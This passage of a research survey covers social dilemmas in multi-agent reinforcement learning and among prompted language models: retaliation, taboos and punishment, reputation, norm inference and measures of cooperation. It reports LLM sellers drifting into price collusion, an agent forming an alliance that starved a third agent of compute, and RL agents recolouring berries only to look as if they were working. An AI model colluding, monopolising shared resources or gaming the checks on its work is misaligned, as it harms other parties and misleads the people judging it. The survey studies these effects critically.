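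The cooperative policy alone is easy to exploit. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with α = 1 and a partner expected to defect, cooperating has a value of 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting has a value of 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent keeps cooperating with a defector. Against a PPO agent that learned only from its own reward, it earned 0.7 points per round, while the PPO agent earned 3.7.

Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch. It adds up how much worse its partner's actions have been for it than those of a cooperative partner would be. When the total exceeds a threshold, it uses the harmful policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. The researchers tested this in three repeated games against PPO agents that kept learning. One was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10 and both do well if they name high numbers,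 but each gains by going slightly lower than the other. The combined scores were:

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with pre-trained switching agent | PPO with switching agent that also learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

PPO cooperated when its partner made defection unprofitable, even when both started learning at the same time, so its failure to cooperate with itself was not a fixed property of the algorithm.

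The benefit was smaller in a two-agent version of Cleanup. The combined score was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for PPO with the switching agent and 18 for PPO with the purely cooperative agent. These scores overlapped widely across five runs. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing the work. An agent removed from play cannot clean the river, so an agent that removes its partner also hurts itself.

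### Collusion and conformity among prompted models

Language models can also produce harmful group behaviour without being trained on the outcome. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave groups of models roles, goals and rules in their prompts. The models could adapt to the conversation, but their weights did not change. Any opportunism therefore came from earlier training and the prompt, not from training on the game's reward.

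In one experiment, three sellers offered identical goods that cost them 10 each. In each of ten rounds, the sellers posted prices and could message each other, and the cheapest seller won the sale. If all three charged 15, they would split a profit of 5 and make 1.67 each, but a seller that cut its price to 14 would make 4 that round. No prompt mentioned coordination. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed high.

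This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it also described a patient, reward-seeking personality. The difference between none and three is suggestive, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six if the two prompts had the same effect. Huang and colleagues' formal definition of collusion also requires that sellers deter one another from cutting prices. They recorded only the prices, so their experiment shows an outcome resembling collusion but does not establish that such deterrence sustained it.

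In another experiment, agents formed an alliance. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed 10 hours on a shared processor, split into stages of 6 and 4 hours, but only 20 hours in total were affordable. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and in some logs it gave "Creating an ally" as its reason. When moving another agent up was free, A and C tended to use up the affordable hours, and B finished neither stage.

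Huang and colleagues treat this as harmful monopolisation, but the alliance also made the group more productive in one respect, completing two whole jobs where an ordinary queue would have completed none. Under the stated rules, a queue would let all three agents finish the first stage but leave too little cheap time for anyone to finish the second. The alliance did exploit B, which lost even the $500 it would have received for its first stage, but the shortage would have left jobs unfinished in any case.

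Conformity has a different cause, because the agents gain nothing by misleading anyone. In a news-checking task, seven agents relied on popular sources, three examined specialist ones, and another summarised the evidence and gave a verdict. The story was false, but the summarising agent judged it true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that this agent gave too much weight to the majority's repeated appeals to popular sources.

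In a second task, a moderator had to choose between two repairs for a faulty phone. When seven analysts favoured the wrong repair and three engineers favoured the right one, a moderator that initially preferred the right repair always switched to the wrong one by the end. When the numbers were reversed, a moderator that initially preferred the wrong repair switched to the right one in three-quarters of runs. The moderator thus tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right.

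## Taboos and punishment: agents that learn to enforce rules

An agent that retaliates, like the one built by Morri and colleagues, punishes a partner for harming it. Human groups also rely on third-party punishment, in which bystanders punish rule-breaking that did not harm them. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained groups of agents to punish in this way in a world with a poisonous berry. Groups with a taboo on that berry learned to avoid it, and they learned faster when a harmless berry was also taboo.

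### A slow poison and a reward for punishing

Eight agents gather berries on a small grid for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours, and each is worth 4 points. They regrow so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries also give 4 points, but they poison the agent that eats them. The poison takes effect 100 steps later, and from then on each berry earns that agent only 1 point. The difficulty is temporal credit assignment, as with overharvesting in Harvest. This is not a social dilemma, because the poison harms nobody else.

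Suppose an agent eats one berry every 10 steps and the poison does not wear off. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, the later losses are worth about 11 points at the moment of eating, against a gain of 4, so the agent should avoid pink berries. But it eats about ten other berries before the poison takes effect, and any of them could appear to be the cause.

Agents can also fire a beam, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the other agents see it marked in a different colour, but it cannot see its own mark. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. That gain equals almost four berries, but the group loses 20 points. If the target is unmarked, the group loses 55.

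The experiment compared three conditions. Each population had 12 independent learners, and a random eight of them played in each episode.

| Condition | Taboo berries | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | Pink | 15 |
| Silly rule | Pink and one harmless colour | 15 |

A "silly rule" is one with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code. The two taboos look alike to the agents because breaking either one brings the same mark and punishment.

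### A gain in the middle of training

Agents with either set of rules soon learned to spend less time poisoned, while agents without rules never did. The agents with rules also ended up with a higher collective return, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

The agents learned in a fixed order. They first stopped losing points by hitting unmarked agents. They then hit marked agents more often as they got better at catching violators. They began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishment also declined because there were fewer violators.

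Groups with the pointless rule at first ate more taboo berries and punished more than groups with one taboo. They then learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly. Late in training, they ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many colours were off limits.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods of about 100 million steps and compared the collective returns of the two groups with rules in each. The pointless rule brought a significant gain in three of them:

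| Training steps (millions) | t (28 degrees of freedom) | p | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–400 | 3.94 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |
| 400–500 | 3.26 | 0.003 | 1.2 |
| 500–600 | 2.43 | 0.022 | 0.9 |

The last column is calculated from the t values and the 15 populations per condition. With ten comparisons, the threshold for significance is p < 0.005, and only the first two results meet it. The paper's abstract says that the extra taboo "further improves overall returns", but these tests support only a temporary gain.

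### Why practice at punishing should help

Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to enforcement skills that work for any rule. Whichever rule was broken, the punisher has to notice a marked agent, chase it and hit it, whereas obeying a rule requires recognising the particular berry it forbids. A pointless taboo produces more violators, so agents get more practice at punishing. Once punishment is quick and reliable, an agent that eats a pink berry loses 35 points soon afterwards, which is much easier to learn from than a poison that acts 100 steps later.

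Differences between populations fit the explanation. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million (r = −0.79). In populations that also had the pointless rule, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

The researchers also tested trained agents one at a time in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Agents from groups with the pointless rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more inclined to avoid the pink berry. Early punishment was again associated with later avoidance, with correlations of −0.86 under the important rule alone and −0.46 under both rules.

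These correlations could also arise if some populations learn everything faster. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, because the experimenters decided which populations had the extra taboo. However, the extra taboo also meant that agents were hit more often, which could have taught them to look at a berry's colour before eating. Giving agents marked dummies to hit, without the extra taboo, would separate this effect from the effect of practice at punishing. If the practice matters, the dummies should help as much as the extra taboo did.

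The transfer between rules also depends on the environment. Both violations leave the same mark, so an agent that has learned to punish one can also punish the other. Less of the skill might carry over if bystanders had to see the offence and remember who committed it. A useful rule, such as a taboo on a second poisonous berry, should provide as much practice as a pointless one.

### When a pointless rule is worth its cost

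While agents are still breaking the pointless rule, each punishment lowers the group's score by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, so preventing one poisoning makes up for one punishment if the agent would have eaten at least seven more berries. Once everyone obeys, the rule lowers the score only slightly, because the agents only have to avoid one harmless berry colour out of 24.

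A pointless rule should therefore help most when a group is still poor at enforcement, when violations of the useful rule are too rare to provide much practice, and when the harm from those violations is serious but hard for an individual to trace. A group that already punishes reliably would get only the drawbacks. Köster and colleagues tested a single pointless rule, so their results do not show how many such rules a group could have before they did more harm than good.

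### What the designers supplied

| | Supplied by the designers | Learned by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Which colours are taboo | Which colours lead to punishment, and how to avoid them |
| Detection | An automatic mark that is never wrong | That marked agents are worth hitting and unmarked ones are not |
| Punishment | The beam, its costs and the 35-point reward | How to chase, aim and fire |

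Agents learn to seek out and punish violators mainly because doing so earns 15 points, while eating a berry earns 4. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that punishment would arise on its own. The reward is the same for every taboo, so the agents would presumably enforce a harmful rule just as readily. Envious agents in Harvest had a different reason to punish, since their intrinsic reward penalized them for earning less than others.

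### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the taboo emerges from the agents' own behaviour. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, every agent receives a record of what the potential shooter saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval. Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a network that predicts which situations the group disapproves of.

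The classifier's output then determines an intrinsic reward. An agent gains α if it fires when the output is at least 0.5, and loses β if it fires when the output is lower. If it doesn't fire, the intrinsic reward is zero. In one game α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, and in the other they were 1 and 2.

This arrangement can turn a slight habit into a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier with equal total weight on shots and on decisions not to shoot, although agents hold fire far more often. An output above 0.5 therefore means only that a situation is more typical of shots than of decisions not to shoot. Suppose agents have equally many chances to shoot at grey and at red agents, and happen to fire at 4% of the grey ones and 2% of the red. An accurate classifier gives about 0.57 for grey and 0.40 for red. The agents are then rewarded for hitting grey agents and penalized for hitting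 red ones, so the difference grows.

They tested the method in two games in which agents had to agree on what work to do as well as do it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant 384 berry sites in red, green or blue. Each site's growth rate is proportional to the number of berries of its colour, so a map with a single colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one. All other berries are worth 1 point. Planting earns nothing, so each agent scores more by eating while the others plant.

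The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one kind, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing.

In both games, agents take on the colour of the work they last did and tend to turn grey when they eat without working. The first hit from a beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points and removes the agent for 25 steps.

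### Useful agreement on an unpopular colour

Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents with 20 random seeds in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Cleanup, and compared them with A3C agents that had no intrinsic reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half the sites on average. In Cleanup, the groups concentrated on one kind of pollution. The collective return, which includes losses from punishment but excludes the intrinsic reward, rose in both games.

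The number of shots stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Cleanup, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents shot. Free-riders became more likely to be shot than agents that planted the dominant colour.

Some groups settled on planting mostly blue, which no agent prefers. This was worse than settling on red or green, because if everyone eats the same number of berries, an all-red or all-green map yields an average of 1.5 points per berry and an all-blue map only 1. But it was still better than no agreement, because an all-blue map grows berries three times as fast as an even mix and yields about 2.25 times as many points.

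Three further tests in Cleanup, with ten seeds each, examined parts of the method:

- The main experiments stopped training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When it kept learning, the collective return rose early and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that the classifier forgets how to judge a behaviour that agents have stopped showing.
- When agents learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves, they did better than ordinary A3C agents but worse than with public records.
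- When α and β were both 0.9, less than the value of an apple, the return was slightly lower but still above that of ordinary A3C agents.

The designers no longer chose the taboo or marked its violators automatically, but they still gave every agent the knowledge that the beam was a sanction and an intrinsic reward for punishing in line with the group. The colours also made the relevant behaviour visible. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier, which looks at a single image, can learn only norms with a visible cue.

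When nearly every berry was already the same colour, agents had little left to plant, so those that ate turned grey and looked like free-riders. They learned to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries just to look as if they were doing useful work. Vinitsky and colleagues also changed the colour rule, so that agents turn grey less often as one berry colour comes to dominate.

### A rule on public display

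In the 2024 workshop paper *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues took the opposite approach and made the designers' rule easier to see. They placed an "altar" displaying the approved colour, red, in the middle of Allelopathic Harvest. An agent that steps on the altar keeps the colour in memory. An agent gains a net 10 points for hitting an agent of any colour but red, and loses 10 for hitting a red one. The target loses 10 either way.

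The study compared the altar version with two others. One kept the same rewards but had no altar, so the rule was hidden. The other had no rule and neither rewarded nor charged agents for punishing. Without a rule, the agents never agreed on a colour. Both groups with a rule planted more than 95% of the map red, but the altar group earned more from berries after subtracting penalties for being hit. The altar group also kept punishing free-riders, while the hidden-rule group largely stopped punishing even though several of its agents still did not plant red.

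Trivedi and colleagues suggest that agents learned to connect the altar's message with the rewards for punishing. But the altar showed red throughout these experiments, so an agent could have learned to punish every agent that was not red without reading the altar. A better test would vary the approved colour between episodes and measure whether agents change their targets after visiting the altar.

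### Reputation in place of a beam

Agents can also punish by refusing to cooperate with those who have behaved badly. In Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 500 Q-learners meet in random pairs for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each sees only its own and its partner's reputation, which is good or bad. After the round, a fixed social norm assigns a new reputation based on what the agent did and to whom:

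| Norm | Defects against a bad partner | Defects against a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Cooperates with a good partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

The two successful norms let an agent refuse to cooperate with a bad partner and keep its good reputation. Under Image Score and Shunning, the same refusal earns a bad reputation, so agents that punish defectors become targets themselves. In the berry world, the 35-point reward for hitting a marked agent solved a similar problem by making justified punishment more rewarding than aggression.

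Even under a good norm, defection prevails unless enough agents cooperate selectively. Once their number passes a critical threshold, the population rapidly shifts to cooperation. This threshold is lower under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Chiva Gil also found that the learning algorithm strongly affects whether a population reaches the threshold, and that reputation works better among learners than earlier studies had reported. In this work, a central system assigns the reputations without false reports. Letting agents exchange gossip instead is a planned next step.

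In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and Yao, 2025), the agents assign reputations themselves. Each agent has one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours, and it learns to give ratings that influence them for its own benefit. Cooperation became more common and more stable, partly because agents with similar strategies formed clusters. The method needs no predefined norm, but it still adjusts agents' rewards according to their reputations, so the designers supply the reason to care about reputation.

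### Inferring rules with language models

Language models can read a rule, which makes some of this learning unnecessary. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the prompt states the norms, and agents can report violators, who may then be removed and earn nothing more. One agent's gain is another's loss in these settings, so an agent may benefit from removing a rival whether or not the rival broke a rule, much as in the commons game.

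When nobody states the rules, an agent has to infer them from how others react. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives a language-model agent several possible sources of rules and adjusts how much the agent relies on each one according to how well it predicts the community's criticism. When more community members were around, the agent learned to disregard a source that the community did not follow. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) showed that, even without sanctions, agents can infer norms by watching experienced agents and can pass them on as members leave and join.

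Pointless rules are useful for testing this ability because a model cannot have learned them from its training data. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 such rules, including one that requires agents to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble".

Current models often infer rules that do not exist. In *NormGym* (2026), 43% of the rules that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated after interacting with others were spurious, and another 29% were generic advice about the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct. Many of the spurious rules were about areas that agents should supposedly stay in or avoid. A model that enforced the rules it inferred could punish others for breaking a norm that nobody else holds.

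## What the cases share: the effects of rewards, environments and learning methods

The seven sets of experiments described so far differ in what earned the agents reward and in what the agents exploited.

| Case | The reward pays for | It leaves out | Exploited | Limits on the exploitation | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and Wolfpack | Apples; captures, with a bonus for joint ones | Harm to a rival | A rival agent, removed from play | Plentiful apples, short removals | Several policies of each type |
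| Commons game | Apples | Regrowth that others lose | The shared apples, then rival agents | Removal of harvesters, walls | 1 in a 2026 replication |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden, or finding the hiders | Physical plausibility | Flaws in the simulator | Counter-strategies, a penalty for leaving the arena | 3 |
| Inequity aversion | Apples, minus a penalty for unequal payoffs | Why the payoffs differ | Guilty agents, by selfish ones | Guilt in nearly the whole group, fines | 8 in a 2026 retest |
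| Social influence | Apples, plus changes in others' actions | Whether a change helps the other agent | Possibly agents under threat | Freedom to ignore messages | 5 of the best setting |
| Exploiting a learner | An agent's own score | The partner's score | The partner's way of learning | Refusal, retaliation | 8 for the language models |
| Taboos | Berries, plus hits on marked agents | Whether the taboo is useful | Rule-breakers, as a source of reward | A loss for hitting unmarked agents | 15 populations per set of rules |

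Agents in Gathering, the commons game and the prisoner's dilemma could gain at others' expense. These incentives are an obvious explanation for their behavior, but not the only one if agents with the same rewards behave differently. Several newer studies systematically vary the incentives or the learning method, which gives a better idea of how much each contributes.

### How much reward the players would have to share

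One way to measure the strength of a dilemma is to ask how much reward the players would have to share before each of them preferred to cooperate. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses an arrangement called reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i's return then becomes

R′ᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' returns)

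The self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. A low level means a severe dilemma. The lowest possible level for n agents is 1/n, where all agents have the same team reward.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1), each player keeps s and gives 1 − s to the other:

| The other player | Return from cooperating | Return from defecting |
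|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 4s |
| Defects | 4(1 − s) = 4 − 4s | s + (1 − s) = 1 |

Cooperating is better in the first row if 3 > 4s, and in the second if 4 − 4s > 1. Both conditions hold when s is below 0.75, so cooperation is the best reply once each player gives away more than a quarter of its reward. At exactly 0.75, the two choices tie.

In the river game, a player that cleans loses 1 point overall and gives each of the three others 2 points. If players keep a share s of their own rewards and exchange the rest, a player gains by cleaning when 2(1 − s) > s, or when s is less than two thirds.

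Sharing rewards can also partly resolve a dilemma. Suppose four players pay into a fund that triples the first part of each contribution, doubles the rest and splits the proceeds equally. A player will pay in the first part if it keeps less than three quarters of its reward, but will contribute everything only if it keeps less than half.

### Estimates for three games

In larger games, nobody can calculate the level directly, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* estimates it by training agents with PPO. Each agent had its own network, and training began with a single player and added others one at a time, all on individual reward. The researchers then gradually lowered s, training for 18 million environment steps at each value, to see when the selfish groups began to cooperate. The estimate is the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best one measured.

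They applied this to three games from Melting Pot, which includes later versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The last column below gives each share as the weight an agent puts on another agent's reward, relative to its own.

| Game | Players | Share each can keep | Weight on each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75% | 0.33 |
| River game | 4 | 67% | 0.17 |
| Harvest | 7 | 29–33% | 0.33–0.40 |
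| Cleanup | 7 | 25–29% | 0.40–0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

Harvest and the prisoner's dilemma are about equally severe when measured by the weight on each other player. The shares alone make Harvest look far more severe because they don't account for agents in larger groups dividing what they give away among more recipients.

The difference between Harvest and Cleanup is less certain. In Cleanup, the result at a share of 29% was worse than the best result with p = 0.06, which met the study's significance threshold of 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

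The estimates also depend on how the agents learned. In Harvest, groups recovered from overharvesting in all five seeds when agents kept 29%, with an average return of 540. At 33%, the average return was 295 and varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 171), even though the incentives were identical. Groups of agents that had previously played only alone learned to cooperate even when they kept a share slightly above the estimated limit. The self-interest level therefore partly measures how hard it is for a group to abandon selfish behaviour it has already learned.

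### A learning failure that looks like a dilemma

In Externality Mushrooms, individual and group interests appear to conflict. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the other four. Agents trained directly on their own rewards ate almost only red mushrooms and earned low returns.

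Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green one gets only 0.4 points at first, but it benefits later when others eat the additional green mushrooms. Even a completely selfish agent does better by eating green mushrooms, so sharing rewards did not improve the outcome. Agents trained with PPO did not learn to eat them because the benefit arrives many steps later.

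Agents did discover it when training began with one player. A lone agent gets the full 2 points for a green mushroom, so it learns to prefer green before the others arrive. Both kinds of training gave agents the same individual incentives in the final five-player game and differed only in the order in which agents met their partners. Without that comparison, selfish rewards would have seemed to explain the low returns.

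The learning algorithm had a similar effect in the commons game, where deep Q-networks recovered from the collapse and PPO did not. Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO does not recover because it learns only from recent episodes, which contain few examples of better behavior once the agents strip the map every time. Deep Q-networks also learn from older, stored experience.

### Exploration and shared networks

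The same payoffs can also produce high or low cooperation depending on how much the agents explore. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 900 agents on a grid repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. All of them used one Q-network, whose only inputs were the last actions of the agent and each neighbour. The agents chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature τ controls exploration. The temperature fell during 95,000 training steps, and the researchers then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning.

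In one setting, each agent received a reward of 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 1.25 and the cooperator −0.25. Cooperation was relatively high when the average temperature, which controls how much agents explore, was at most 0.2 over the first half of training. It fell steadily as exploration increased. This pattern held across 30 seeds, and changing the optimiser, the network size or the amount of stored experience did not remove it.

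Defecting earns an agent 0.25 more than cooperating in any single round, and mutual cooperation was better only for the pair. Agents that stopped cooperating were therefore not abandoning an action that always paid best. The payoffs stayed the same, so they cannot explain why cooperation depended on exploration.

The proposed explanation is that the shared network trains on conflicting data. Each agent's random actions change what its neighbours experience, and all of this experience goes into a single training set. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but only temporary noise among defectors later, and the network's input is the same in both cases. As exploration increased, the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together.

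At the test temperature of 0.1, an agent that values cooperation 0.3 points above defection cooperates about 95% of the time. If the difference is 0.01, it cooperates about 52% of the time. The researchers counted a fall below 55% as a collapse, so a collapse can mean that agents have become nearly indifferent, without most of them defecting. They also report a test with exploration switched off, but it used a temperature of 1, which makes actions more random under their own formula.

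The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment that gave the network two more inputs, the current temperature and the stage of training. With these inputs, cooperation remained stable or rose slightly as exploration increased. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks provided weaker evidence. It made cooperation less sensitive to heavy exploration, but cooperation was so much lower overall that the researchers had to set the threshold for collapse at 15%.

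More exploration does not always reduce cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analysed agents that learn separately and receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Let z be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, D the value of cooperating minus that of defecting, and η the weight on the bonus. Apart from a constant that sets the speed of learning, the agent's policy changes at the rate

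dz/dt = D − ηz

If D stayed at −1, z would settle at −1/η. With η = 0.1, the agent would almost never cooperate, but with η = 0.5 it would cooperate about 12% of the time.

In Geng and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the players' actions also affect the state of the environment. Some continued cooperation helps keep the environment prosperous, which makes cooperation more valuable to agents that care enough about the future. An intermediate amount of exploration can therefore lead the agents to cooperate from any starting policy. Geng and colleagues assume that agents estimate values much faster than they change their policies, which may not hold in real training.

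The two studies differ in the game, the algorithm and whether agents share a network, so they do not show which difference reverses the effect. One could find out by training separate and shared networks in both games with the same algorithm.

### Who meets whom, and what they know

Payoffs also don't specify how often the same agents meet. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 separate Q-learners on networks and had them play a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. Each agent saw only its opponent's previous action. The payoffs were R = 0.2, S = −0.3, T = 0.3 and P = −0.2.

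The experiments used 100 generated networks of each of three types. One type links each pair of agents with a fixed probability. When that probability was above 0.2, most groups in these networks ended in complete mutual defection. Agents with many neighbours rarely meet the same one twice in a row, so they have less to gain from building a cooperative relationship.

Son and colleagues compare this to a lower discount factor, γ. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating is worth 20 points at γ = 0.99, while always defecting is worth −19.5. At γ = 0.2, both are worth 0.25.

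The arrangement of links between agents also affects cooperation. In another type of network, the researchers rewired some links to distant agents while keeping the average number of neighbours at four. Mutual defection increased as the average path between agents became shorter, perhaps because defection spread faster. But rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents that share neighbours, so path length may not be the only cause. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation* likewise found little cooperation on networks with long-range shortcuts, even when exploration was low.

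In a second experiment, agents could choose their partners from the whole group. When agents saw only their opponent's last action, also telling them who the opponent was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it chooses, while a cooperative agent attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each one separately. When agents saw the opponent's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation exceeded 50% even when they were told its identity, and over 20 seeds it no longer differed clearly from the result without identities. More information can thus help exploiters before it helps their victims, even when payoffs stay the same.

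### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may have learned habits that work only with those partners. For example, two agents might learn to take turns cleaning a river, but one of them might then keep cleaning for a new partner that never takes its turn. Melting Pot tests for this by placing trained agents among partners they did not train with, so a high score in training does not guarantee a high score on the test.

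Such experiments need a lot of computing power. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine social dilemma games, most of them based on Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of training in a simple two-player game took about 3 hours, compared with about 150 hours using a standard training library. This speedup makes it more practical to run enough seeds to tell a reliable effect from chance.

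They also tested reward exchange. The columns show the weight an agent put on each other agent's reward, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (team reward):

| Average return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
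| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or more valuable gold together, a small weight on others' rewards was enough to get good results. In Gift Refinement, where tokens gain value when agents give them away, only a team reward worked well.

A team reward removes all conflict of interest, but in Cleanup it produced little more than half the return of a weight of 0.5. Guo and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because an agent with a team reward also earns points for apples it did nothing to produce. Sharing reward weakens the conflict but makes it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions were useful.

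### The same game with different labels

Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for their games, using agents trained on team reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual reward as defectors. They found that the main motive to defect was fear in Harvest and greed in Cleanup. In Harvest, a single defector could ruin the group by taking the last apple in each patch, but an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated.

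*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* reports a different result for Harvest, where an agent gained by defecting no matter how many others cooperated. Its cooperators had learned with partly shared rewards instead of a team reward, and the layout of its rebuilt game differs. The two studies also disagree about Mushrooms, which Guo and colleagues classify as a dilemma with fear. Their defectors may have failed to discover the long-term value of green mushrooms. Agents in the other study also failed to discover it when they did not start their training alone. A poorly trained policy can thus make a learning problem look like a conflict of interest in a Schelling diagram.

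### What the collective return hides

A group can earn a higher collective return without having learned to work together well. In Harvest, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level* found that seven agents with a team reward collected less in total than one trained agent did alone, so the group would have earned more if six of them had stayed idle. Because a group with an idle agent can score well, Jaques and colleagues excluded seeds with an idle agent from their Harvest results.

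The collective return also doesn't show who does the work. After training with reward exchange in Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river full-time and ate no apples. If each of the other six ate 100 apples and all agents kept 25% of their reward, the cleaner would receive 75 points from the others and each harvester would end up with 87.5. Without the transfers, the cleaner would have nothing and each harvester would have 100. The collective return is 600 in both cases. Whether the arrangement is fair depends on whether agents actually receive the transferred rewards or the exchange is only a training signal.

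Guo and colleagues therefore added a measure of behaviour to each game, such as the number of apples left in Harvest or the amount of water cleaned in Cleanup. These measures can mislead too. In the open Harvest map, agents trained to care only about others left about 38 apples standing, compared with 24 for agents with a team reward, but their return was about 255 instead of 420. They left apples for one another that nobody picked. A group that never harvests would have the best conservation score, so researchers need to report both return and behaviour.

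### Steering agents by predicted reward

Instead of waiting to find out what behaviour a reward produces, Caftory and colleagues propose choosing a group outcome and learning a reward that leads to it. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction, repeats four steps:

1. The agents play complete episodes, each acting only on what it can see.
2. A chosen measure, such as efficiency or equality, determines which of two episodes was better for the group.
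3. A shared network learns to assign a reward to each observation and action, so that the better episode has the higher total.
4. Each agent updates its policy with PPO to earn more of this predicted reward, which replaces the reward from the game.

If the predicted rewards in episodes x and y add up to s_x and s_y, the network gives the probability that x is better as

P(x better than y) = exp(s_x) / (exp(s_x) + exp(s_y))

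With totals of 12 and 10, the probability is about 0.88. If y was the better episode, training lowers the rewards predicted for what happened in x and raises those for y.

Over five runs in the commons game, agents trained this way escaped the collapse, while ordinary PPO agents did not. In one version, which compares whole episodes, the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others. Nobody had programmed this distinction, which matches the rule for how apples regrow. A second version, which compares individual agents' experiences, showed no significant difference between these rewards, yet its agents also avoided the collapse. The method may therefore work for some reason other than learning to spare isolated apples.

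Agents in the second version became less equal when efficiency was the only goal. When the measure was efficiency multiplied by equality, both versions eventually reached high equality. The main comparison was with PPO agents that learned from individual rewards. A comparison with agents trained on a team reward would be a harder test, since a team reward raised the return in the rebuilt Harvest from 67 to 420 without a predictor.

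The method assumes that someone can measure the outcome for the whole group and that a single number expresses what the group should achieve. In the experiments, a formula compared episodes without error, whereas human judges would be inconsistent and might disagree with each other. Caftory and colleagues tested only one game, with agents that were alike, and describe the result as a proof of concept.

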